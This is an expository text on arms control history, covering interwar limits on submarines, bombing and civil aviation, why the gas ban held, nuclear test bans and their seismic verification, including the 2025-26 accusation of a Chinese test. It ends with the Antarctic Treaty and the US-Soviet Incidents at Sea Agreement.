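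The protocol was less than three years old when Britain went to war with Germany on 3 September 1939. That day a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. The captain had orders to follow the prize rules and apparently mistook the liner for an armed cruiser. Over the following months Germany gradually loosened its orders, while Britain again armed merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and ram them if they could. In May 1940, British submarines received orders to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had breached the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, citing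 the British and American orders.

Retaliation in kind was also a poor sanction against submarine attacks on merchant ships. Britain depended on imports by sea, so Germany had much to gain from sinking the ships that carried them. Germany had comparatively few merchant ships of its own to lose, because the British blockade had already stopped much of its overseas trade.

### Abolishing bombers or abolishing bombing

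German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. Far more died in the trenches, but many politicians came to expect that the next war would begin with the destruction of cities. Existing law did little to reassure them. At The Hague, states had agreed to temporary bans on dropping projectiles from balloons and forbidden attacks on "undefended" towns. They negotiated a fuller code in 1923 but never adopted it. It would have allowed bombing only of military targets, with a stricter test for targets in cities far from the fighting than for those near the front.

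The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, was the most serious attempt to improve on earlier efforts. Delegates could abolish bombers, an object-based limit, or bombing, an activity-based one, but they found it hard to do either without the other.

An agreement to abolish bombers, or "offensive" aircraft in general, had to define them, and the conference's Air Commission failed to do so. In May 1932 it decided that all air armaments could be used offensively to some extent, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932). It had already rejected, by 22 votes to 7, a German motion to class all military aviation as offensive and abolish or internationalise it. Germany had little to lose from the motion, because the Treaty of Versailles already barred it from having an air force. In June, President Hoover proposed both scrapping all bombing planes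 and prohibiting all bombardment from the air.

Hansard (1934), the official record of British parliamentary debates, reprints the conference's resolution of 23 July 1932, which contained two bans. The first absolutely prohibited air attack on civilians. The second abolished all bombing between the parties, but only "subject to agreement" on measures to make the rule effective. Those measures included limits on the number and characteristics of military aircraft, regulation of civil aircraft, and an international regime for civil aircraft that exceeded the limits.

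A ban on attacking civilians would have been much easier to adopt by itself. But the Spanish delegate de Madariaga (1932), in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, thought it "would remain purely theoretical" unless states also confined bombing to military objectives or abolished it entirely. He recommended settling the question of a total ban first. His advice was sound, because bombing was inaccurate and many factories, ports and railway stations stood in cities, but it meant that states had to agree on the more complicated question of restricting bombing before they could agree to ban attacks on civilians.

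### The problem of the airliner

Limits on air forces would also have had to deal with civil aviation. Airliners of the early 1930s could carry bombs, and the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals on the Internationalisation* (1932) states that putting weapons on a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. Disarmament would have made this problem worse. If two rivals each had 500 military aircraft and one also had 100 convertible airliners, that state would have a 20% advantage. If both then scrapped their air forces, it would be the only one with aircraft it could use as bombers.

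France proposed that only International Air Transport Unions could own transport aircraft above a certain size. States would forbid building or possessing larger aircraft outside the scheme. An assembly of member states would decide on routes, a council would grant concessions to international operating companies, and a managing committee would supervise the companies. The companies would recruit pilots from all the member states, which would also share out the orders for new aircraft. The League would have a permanent right to requisition the fleet, and the states would promise not to requisition or capture any of it.

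France also saw economic benefits, such as less duplication and lower subsidies. The memorandum concedes that size limits might not stop military use of the smaller national aircraft, and suggests limiting engine power as well. A more basic weakness was that the airliners would still have to land at airfields owned by the states. On the first day of a war, only a promise would stop a state's army from seizing the airliners on its own airfields.

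Other governments had different objections, and some had mixed views. Stanley Baldwin, a senior member of the British government, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". *World police for world peace* (2009) reports that he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control. In the *Draft Proposals by the United Kingdom Delegation* (League of Nations, 1933), Britain formally asked the conference to examine this combination. In the discussion that February, the American delegate replied that his country's geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to a press report, *Regulation of Aviation*.

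Britain then proposed a complete treaty, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933). It would have abolished bombing at once, with one exception, and left a permanent commission to work out how to abolish military aircraft. In the meantime, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States could keep 500 military aeroplanes each. No plane could weigh more than three tons unladen, except for flying boats and troop carriers, although troop carriers can generally carry bombs too.

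The draft was much milder on civil aviation than the French plan. It would have required states to forbid the building of civil aircraft "with a view to their eventual use for war purposes". League representatives could inspect aircraft, and governments would have to suspend the licence of any that the inspectors judged to break the rule. This would have covered an airliner with hidden bomb racks, but not an ordinary airliner that somebody might later fit with them, which was what worried France.

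Under the draft treaty, a party at war could temporarily suspend the ceilings on its forces, but not the ban on bombing, the ban on gas or the London submarine rules. These three rules would also have had no expiry date, while most of the treaty was to last five years. A state at war could therefore have built as many aircraft as it liked, but would still have been bound not to bomb with them. The draft expressly preserved the right of a state attacked with gas to retaliate with gas. It also provided for a commission to investigate alleged use quickly, which the Geneva Protocol lacked.

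### Police bombing and the collapse

The one exception to the bombing ban was "for police purposes in certain outlying regions". Britain used aircraft to control parts of its empire, especially Iraq and the frontiers of India, because they were cheaper than ground troops. Scovill, in a thesis on this policy of "air control", attributes the Royal Air Force's survival as a separate service partly to the policy's success. The government told Parliament in July 1932 that Britain relied on aircraft for this work more than any other power did (Hansard, 1932).

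Delegates objected strongly to the exception when they debated it in May 1933. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Aerial Bombing* (1933), someone asked sarcastically why remote regions should enjoy fruits of civilisation denied to those nearer the capital. The Chinese delegate, Wellington Koo, cited his country's suffering under foreign air raids. The American delegate said that the ban must be "absolute, unqualified and universal", because any exception would weaken the growing conviction that bombing was a crime. Anthony Eden replied for Britain that bombing unruly tribes avoided the heavier casualties of sending troops, that a warning was usually enough, and that Britain would list the regions concerned. According to Hansard's *Disarmament Conference British Air Policy* (1933), Baldwin was asked in Parliament three days later whether the government would reconsider, and he only restated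 the policy.

The Americans objected on principle, but there was also a practical objection. A state that may bomb villages on a frontier needs bombs, aircraft to drop them and trained crews. The exception would have kept all three in existence, and a squadron could fly home from Iraq. It would also have replaced a complete ban on bombing with one that left states to argue over which regions were outlying and what counted as police work.

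The quarrel over civil aviation and police bombing was only one reason the conference failed. Germany was demanding equality with powers that had never disarmed to its level, and France wanted guarantees of its security first. Germany walked out in October 1933. By May 1934, the American delegate, Norman H. Davis, was describing "hopes dimmed" (Davis, 1934). At about the same time, the conference's president suggested a new bombing ban to the French foreign minister. According to Time magazine, the ban still allowed police bombing and now also allowed the bombing of submarines, and the minister, whose country had a large submarine fleet, "was not impressed".

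In June 1934 the conference told its Air Committee to resume work on the July 1932 resolution, but little came of it. A British minister told Parliament that the Air Commission had last met on 17 March 1933 and that no progress on supervising civil aviation was possible (Hansard, 1936).

States settled for the rule that de Madariaga had thought too weak on its own. In 1938 the League of Nations Assembly, with 49 states represented, adopted the principles that intentional bombing of civilians was illegal and that airmen must aim only at legitimate and identifiable military objectives (Hansard, 1939).

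### How restraint in the air broke down

When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, on condition that their opponents also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Poland heavily, arguing that Warsaw had defences and so was not an "undefended" city. Poland could do little in return and made one air attack on Germany, against a factory.

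The restraint lasted longer between Britain and Germany. CNAS quotes German orders to the air force not to provoke an air war and, later, to attack only military and industrial targets. Hitler reserved decisions on "terror attacks" for himself. The British widened their bombing to industrial targets on German soil after Germany bombed Rotterdam. That attack killed about 1,000 people, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. British bombers were so inaccurate that attacks on factories differed from attacks on the cities around them mostly in intention.

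On the night of 24 August 1940, several German crews lost their way and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler publicly promised to destroy British cities, and the London Blitz followed, with each side believing it was retaliating.

An accident of this kind was bound to happen eventually. Suppose each night raid has a 1% chance of hitting a city by mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake is then about 63% over 100 raids (1 − 0.99^100) and about 95% over 300. A ban that depends on the threat of retaliation can survive these mistakes only if the victim can recognise them as mistakes and is willing not to retaliate.

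### Why the gas ban held and the others failed

In their CNAS study, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth explain the record by how desirable and feasible each agreement was. A limit is *desirable* when states see a weapon as horrible and not very useful. It is *feasible* when the limit is clear, armed forces can keep to it, each side can see whether the other does, and only a few states need to agree. Both depend on reciprocity, each state's fear that if it breaks the limit, the enemy will too.

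The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who can barely communicate need a limit that both would pick without discussion. "No gas" is such a limit, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom. Commanders could also keep gas in central stores, so its use would be a deliberate decision. Bombers, by contrast, flew every night against targets that the rules allowed, and tired crews decided in the dark where to drop the bombs.

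This explains the contrast between gas and bombing well, but the other cases less well. The same few powers mattered for all three weapons, so the number of parties can't account for the difference. The 1936 submarine rule was precise and legally binding, but it failed because obeying it usually meant giving up most of a submarine's value. Formal ratification also mattered little, since the United States refrained from using gas in a war in which the protocol did not bind it. The war in Ethiopia shows most clearly that a simple line is not always enough. Italy and Ethiopia had both accepted the gas ban and everyone could see the breach, but only Italy had gas.

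Ethiopia and China are also the best evidence that deterrence was the main cause of restraint, because Italy and Japan used gas on opponents who could not retaliate with gas. But deterrence alone does not explain why gas and bombing turned out differently. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared British bombs, but that fear did not prevent the Blitz.

Gas may also have gone unused because it had little military value. In 1915 the armies hoped that gas would break the stalemate, but by 1939 they knew it would not. If invaded, Britain planned to use ordinary bombs on the beaches, where it thought they would be more effective than gas, and to keep gas for occupied ports full of unprotected dockworkers. This explanation is compatible with deterrence, since g > pc is less likely to hold when g is small. Gas still had some military use, because masks make it harder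 to see, breathe and shoot, so even the threat of gas slows an army down. Bombing civilians, meanwhile, failed to break morale in either country.

Commanders' expectations of a weapon may therefore have mattered more than its capabilities. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, held that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect, apparently without evidence. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), explains restraint by such beliefs, which he calls organisational culture. The Royal Air Force had built itself around strategic bombing and the German navy saw submarines as a way to win a war on trade, while the British and German armies had little enthusiasm for gas. Organisational culture explains all three outcomes more easily than deterrence or the weapons' low value does. But the explanation can become circular if a service's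 culture is inferred from what it later did, and Hitler's orders show that political leaders could overrule their air force, at least for a time.

CNAS suggests that states might have done better to ban military aircraft and submarines outright, and says that such bans would not have required limits on civilian use. But when delegates in Geneva tried to abolish bombers, they had to decide what to do about all large aeroplanes, including civilian ones. A ban on bombing could have left airliners alone, because anyone can see a bomb fall whatever kind of aircraft drops it.

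## Bans on testing: nuclear explosions

Outsiders can observe a nuclear test without inspecting anyone's factories or arsenals. This is one reason the superpowers agreed to restrict tests in 1963, nine years before they accepted any ceiling on missile launchers. Counting warheads would have meant entering each other's most secret buildings. The public also wanted a ban, because fallout from open-air tests reached people far from the test sites. States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

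States test nuclear weapons to find out whether a design works and to gather data for better ones. A state can build a crude fission bomb without testing, and the United States had not tested the design of the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. A compact thermonuclear warhead is much harder to build, and few generals would rely on an untested one. A test ban therefore mainly restricts improvement, and a state may still build more copies of designs it has already tested. China has not openly tested since 1996 but now has about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have roughly 1,000 by 2030, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). Missile flight tests and computer modelling of weapons also remain lawful under a test ban.

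A ban also favours whoever tested most before it began. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests and the Soviet Union about 700, but China only 45. Experts quoted in Defense News (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other states would follow and have a chance to catch up.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a complete ban, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Underground tests were the negotiators' main difficulty. A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. A well-contained underground test is detectable mostly by its seismic waves, which seismologists could not always distinguish from an earthquake's. In doubtful cases, inspectors would have to visit the site.

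By early 1963, the dispute was mainly over the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three and Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. Each number was a political judgement, not a seismologist's, about how much doubt a government should accept. The Soviet Union also had to consider what inspectors might learn by spying.

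The value of a given number of inspections depended on how many tremors were suspicious. Suppose, for illustration, that instruments record 20 Soviet tremors each year that could be either earthquakes or tests, that one of them is a test, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 15% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 35% chance. If better seismometers reduced the doubtful tremors to eight, three visits would have a 37.5% chance. Improving the seismometers would then help slightly more than securing four more inspections. Real inspectors would not choose at random, but a shorter list would help them too.

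The negotiators never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in August 1963, usually called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, the only kind that would have required intrusive inspections, and each party relied on its own instruments to detect banned tests.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did far more for public health than for arms control. Its parties moved their tests underground and kept developing new weapons. France and China did not sign; France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

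### The 150-kiloton threshold

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT), about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Monitors did not have to detect very small tests, as they would under a complete ban, but they had to measure the yield of large ones from thousands of kilometres away, which is harder than showing that a nuclear explosion had happened.

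Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its magnitude, which grows with the logarithm of its yield:

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

Here m is the magnitude, calculated from the seismic waves that distant stations record, and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constants a and b depend on the rock around the explosion and on how well the ground beneath the test site transmits the waves. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude produces a large error in yield. If b is 0.75, an error of 0.2 in m changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.8.

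For the main Soviet test site, Semipalatinsk in what is now Kazakhstan, seismologists commonly use a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. For the American site in Nevada, one common pair is a = 3.92 and b = 0.81. A 100-kiloton explosion, well under the limit, would therefore have these magnitudes:

- Semipalatinsk: 4.45 + 0.75 × 2 = 5.95
- Nevada: 3.92 + 0.81 × 2 = 5.54

Suppose an American analyst who knows only the Nevada test site records the Soviet explosion and applies the Nevada formula. This gives log₁₀(Y) = (5.95 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 2.5, so the analyst would estimate the yield of a lawful test at about 320 kilotons, more than twice the limit.

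The two sites differ because the rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves, while Semipalatinsk lies on old, cold, stable rock that transmits them well. American analysts corrected for this difference but argued for years over the size of the correction. In the example, the right correction is 0.41. An analyst who subtracted only 0.2 would still estimate about 180 kilotons and report a breach.

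In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were likely violations. The Senate had still not approved the treaty because of the arguments over Soviet cheating. Michael Krepon, in a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, calls this delay "Senate limbo." The treaty required the two sides to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the yields of some past explosions, which would have let each calibrate its formula for the other's site. But the exchange was due only on ratification, which the doubts about Soviet compliance were holding up. The Americans therefore could not get the data that might have resolved those doubts.

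### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments got around this problem in 1988 by each measuring one of the other's explosions at close range. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

The American team favoured using a cable in a hole near the bomb to measure the explosion's size. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses sent down the cable show how fast it is shortening. A bigger explosion produces a faster shock wave. This method depends on the rock close to the bomb but not on the thousands of kilometres of ground between the test site and a distant seismometer. The experiment also gave the Americans a Soviet explosion of known size to check their seismic formula against.

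Each side had to let the other's specialists and equipment into a nuclear test site, close to a live device. This was tolerable under the threshold treaty because tests were lawful and announced in advance, so the host knew when the visitors would come and what they would see.

In 1990, the two sides agreed on new verification rules that allowed such measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December. Few tests remained for it to limit, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

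### The comprehensive treaty

A complete ban required a network that could detect small explosions anywhere in the world. The Group of Scientific Experts, which met in Geneva, had been working on this since 1976. Over two decades, its members developed ways for countries to pool seismic data and tested them in worldwide trials. Negotiators later built some of their ideas into the comprehensive treaty's verification system. Daley takes this as evidence that shared technical testing can come before political agreement, but notes that the group worked slowly and within an established arms control system.

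The Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from 1994 to 1996. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the negotiations ended on 9 August 1996 without consensus. India was the main objector. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it on 10 September.

Each party to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty undertakes not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty's International Monitoring System uses different kinds of sensor that complement each other. Seismologists can often recognise an explosion because it pushes outwards in every direction and so produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, produces strong shear waves. But they cannot tell from seismic waves whether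 the explosion was nuclear. Analysts need radioactive traces to establish that, and these may take days to leak out or may never escape.

Of the network's 337 planned facilities, 307 were certified and operating in February 2026, according to a statement by the head of the treaty organisation (Floyd, 2026). The network detected all six North Korean tests. It can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield, and smaller ones at well-studied places. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a study by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, who think that comparing new recordings with those of past explosions may reveal explosions of only a few tons at known test sites.

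The treaty has never entered into force. By October 2026, 188 states had signed it, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 had ratified it by September. It can't take effect until all 44 states named in an annex ratify it. The annex lists the states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. This rule ensures that the treaty won't bind some nuclear powers while leaving others free, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto. Even if each state independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only about 10% (0.95^44).

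The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Russia remains a signatory and presented the withdrawal as a response to the American failure to ratify (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*).

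Until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) enters into force, the ban rests on voluntary moratoria and on signatories' general duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they have signed. In 2016, the five permanent members of the Security Council declared that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the CTBT's purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, but on-site inspections can begin only after it enters into force.

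### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The treaty bans nuclear explosions but does not define them, and laboratories do experiments that come very close to one. In a *subcritical* experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium, but each fission causes on average fewer than one further fission, so the chain reaction dies out. In a *supercritical* experiment, each fission causes on average more than one further fission, so the reaction grows. If scientists let it grow only briefly, in what specialists call a *hydronuclear* test, it may release less energy than the chemical explosives around it.

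The nuclear powers at first wanted to permit some small tests, but each preferred a different limit, from a few pounds of TNT equivalent to hundreds of tons. They then settled on zero, an obvious stopping point of the kind Schelling described. They understood this to rule out any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, but did not write that definition into the treaty.

The Arms Control Association maintains that all five recognised nuclear powers share this understanding, but Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at Middlebury College, told NPR that China and Russia may think the ban permits small chain reactions if the explosion is not too big. If Lewis is right, a state could carry out hydronuclear tests and sincerely deny having broken the ban. The United States ran hydronuclear experiments during the 1958–61 testing moratorium, with nuclear yields of less than half a kilogram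 of TNT, and did not regard them as violations.

No distant sensor can verify compliance with the stricter reading. Suppose a laboratory sets off 50 kilograms of chemical explosive around some plutonium in a tunnel. If the chain reaction dies out, the blast is equivalent to 50 kilograms of TNT. If the reaction grows until it has released the equivalent of another 100 grams, the total is 50.1 kilograms. A seismometer across the border probably couldn't detect either experiment, let alone tell them apart.

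A radiation detector beside a weapons experiment could reveal a violation of the zero-yield rule by recording the burst of neutrons from a growing chain reaction. In 2023, Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, suggested that states might observe each other's subcritical experiments with such equipment. Checking the rule this way would require the host to let foreigners into the experiment.

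### The charge against China

On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. At first it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or only missile tests. DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, explained in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) that the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke their moratoria. The United States had already accused Russia of supercritical tests in its compliance reports. DiNanno now accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons.

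DiNanno also said that China had hidden its explosions by *decoupling*, or setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity. A bomb in close contact with rock crushes and permanently deforms it, and sends a strong shock into the ground. In a cavity, the energy first spreads through a large space, so the pressure on the walls is lower. If the pressure is low enough for the rock to spring back undamaged, much less of the energy becomes seismic waves. The greatest reduction on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller than it was. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Liang cites, the factor in hard rock would be only 20 to 40. China's past tests at its Lop Nur site were in granite and other rock, not salt.

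Later that month, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw added that a seismic station in Makanchi, Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the time of the alleged test. For comparison, *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for ten Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996.

The Semipalatinsk formula, which seismologists derived from much larger explosions, suggests that a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of roughly 0.0054 kilotons, or five tons. This agrees with the estimate of Christopher Wright, an independent analyst who told Science that a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons" could have caused the shaking. If the source was instead a nuclear bomb in a hard-rock cavity, the yield would be 20 to 40 times larger, or roughly 110 to 220 tons. The tremor is therefore consistent with a mining blast, a nuclear test of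 the size that worries U.S. officials, or a small earthquake. Earthquakes of this size happen hundreds of times a day worldwide.

Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything other than an explosion. NORSAR, an independent Norwegian foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It found that the compression waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as in an explosion, but warned that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them. Lewis found no sign of an explosive test in the public data.

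The treaty organisation first responded that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test (Floyd 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Eleven days later, Floyd added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both too weak for anyone to determine their cause with confidence from those data alone. The two statements are compatible. Chinese officials quoted the first as a refutation, but it was not one, because the organisation does not claim that its network can identify tests this small.

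The locations raise further doubts. An underground explosion can cause a second tremor when the cavity it leaves collapses, which might explain the pair. But Floyd's coordinates put the two events almost 60 kilometres apart, too far for the second to be a collapse caused by the first. Both are also well over 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). The locations are weaker evidence for China than they seem, since seismologists cannot locate such small events precisely. Rodgers and Bermudez examined satellite images of the site in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* and could neither support nor disprove the charge.

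The public evidence is therefore much too weak to establish that China conducted a test. The United States may have better evidence, such as intercepted conversations or radioactive gas collected by aircraft, but it has not shown any. China calls the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia also denies the charge against it. Very small Russian tests would leave even less evidence for outsiders to examine.

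Neither the United States nor Russia has openly resumed explosive testing, but both threatened to in late 2025. Russia has said it is ready to test if the United States does so first. In a UN committee that autumn, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the treaty and said it was not currently pursuing ratification.

On 30 September 2026, American scientists set off a chemical explosion in a tunnel in Nevada to get better at detecting decoupled nuclear tests. They released tracer chemicals with it and recorded it with seismometers, low-frequency sound sensors, electromagnetic sensors and gas samplers. NNSA (2026) compares decoupling to stealth technology, which makes an aircraft look smaller on radar.

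### How much verification is enough

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley summarises, argues that whether verification is adequate depends on more than monitoring technology. Scientists can estimate the smallest explosion a network will detect and how often it will raise false alarms, but governments decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

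Decoupling is the best example for Gallagher's argument. Cold War opponents of a complete ban assumed that a cheating country would find suitable rock, dig a huge cavity unnoticed and leak no radioactive gas, and they insisted that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard all this would be and what the country would risk if caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither could derive from them how much verification was enough. The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections also fits the argument.

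But some gaps in verification are physical. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would not enable a distant seismometer to detect a hydronuclear test. A senator in the 1980s could have doubted American estimates of Soviet yields in good faith, because the formula behind them was uncertain until scientists could calibrate it. Gallagher's account allows for this, since it treats technical evidence as limiting the range of reasonable positions. But it doesn't support the common inference that a treaty is unverifiable if a test could escape detection.

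Politics and technology are also hard to separate in the Lop Nur case, because governments control much of the evidence. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers whose data are mostly closed to outsiders. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, thinks such finer data could settle what happened in 2020. Inspectors at the site could look for cavities by measuring gravity and electrical resistance, or by sending vibrations through the ground. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia, as Floyd describes in Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). No one can order a real inspection until nine more states ratify the treaty.

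Governments could also open their test sites voluntarily. In October 2026, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised. A Chinese account of the same report, 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), adds that they had discussed test sites too, but that the talks were informal and at an early stage. Visits now could reduce suspicion about current work, but would probably do less to establish what happened in 2020, since the evidence has had six years to fade.

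Whether an undetected test matters depends on what a state could learn from it. The National Academy report sorts the possibilities by yield.

| Yield of the test | What a state could do with it | How well remote sensors would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hydronuclear, barely above the critical point | Check safety, correct some computer models and validate some simple fission designs | Could not distinguish it from a lawful experiment |
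| Under 100 tons | Check safety and develop low-yield fission weapons | Might detect it at a well-studied site, but a cavity could hide it |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improve implosion designs and prove compact weapons | Should identify it above about 500 tons, unless a cavity muffles it |

Nothing in the table would let a state confirm that a large thermonuclear weapon works at full yield, which is the main thing a test ban is meant to prevent. But smaller tests are more useful to some states than to others. American designers have data from more than 1,000 explosions that China's 45 tests could not provide. Julien de Troullioud de Lanversin, a nuclear engineer in Hong Kong, told Science that China needs testing much more than the United States does. An American official could therefore reasonably worry about a Chinese test of 200 tons while seeing little use in an American one, and a monitoring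 network good enough to restrain one country may not be good enough for the other.

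## Limits on where and how armed forces operate

Some agreements regulate where armed forces may go, how they behave near a rival, and how much warning they give before gathering in large numbers, without limiting their arsenals. Many of these rules are *confidence-building measures*, such as notification, observation or information exchange, which states adopt to reduce fear of attack. Unlike most arms control agreements, those on Antarctica, on incidents at sea and on military exercises in Europe contain almost no limits on weapons, so their record is a fair test of what rules on operations can achieve on their own.

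### Antarctica

Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) reserves the area south of 60° South for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. The signatories also agreed to ban nuclear explosions there, four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

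The Antarctic Treaty lets armed forces send personnel and equipment to Antarctica for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. The ban on military activity therefore depends partly on purpose, and an inspector can't establish a breach just by finding a naval crew unloading supplies at a research station. To reduce this ambiguity, the treaty requires each party to give advance notice of any military personnel or equipment it sends, so an undeclared platoon would be a breach whatever it was doing. A satellite dish is harder to judge because both a glaciologist and a navy can use it.

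The Antarctic Treaty gives inspectors more freedom than almost any other arms control agreement. They may go anywhere at any time, enter every station, examine ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading, and fly over the whole continent. The treaty sets no quota on inspections and gives the host no right to refuse them. The twelve original parties and later parties that do substantial research in Antarctica may appoint inspectors.

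The superpowers could accept such access because Antarctic stations held few military secrets. They also gave up very little. Nobody's defence depended on Antarctica, and the treaty does not affect rights on the high seas, so warships may still sail in the Southern Ocean.

The strongest motive for sending troops to Antarctica was to support territorial claims. Seven of the twelve states claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952, an Argentine party fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. Article IV did not require any state to renounce its claim or recognise another's, but nothing a state does while the treaty is in force, including stationing troops, can strengthen its claim. This is probably the cleverest part of the treaty, because it weakens the motive for sending troops, which the treaty also bans.

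By 2008 the treaty had 46 members, according to the National Science Foundation, and their meetings had produced further agreements on seals, other living resources and environmental protection. A state that broke the military ban would put these agreements at risk too.

Antarctica is therefore good evidence that states will keep a promise under open inspection when it requires little sacrifice. No party has yet had a strong military reason to break this promise, so the case is poor evidence about promises that require more.

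### Incidents at sea

The American and Soviet navies gave up more when they agreed to stop harassing each other's ships, since each used close approaches to gather intelligence and disrupt the other's operations. In May 1967, Soviet ships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* twice in two days. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs then negotiated the agreement in only two sessions of nine days each. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to their practical approach and the lack of political attention. The two sides signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

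The Incidents at Sea Agreement regulates what crews do when they meet, without limiting the number of ships or where on the high seas they may sail. Ships watching the other side must stay far enough away to avoid a risk of collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides must also report incidents through naval attachés, meet annually to review compliance, and generally give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol added a ban on simulated attacks against non-military ships.

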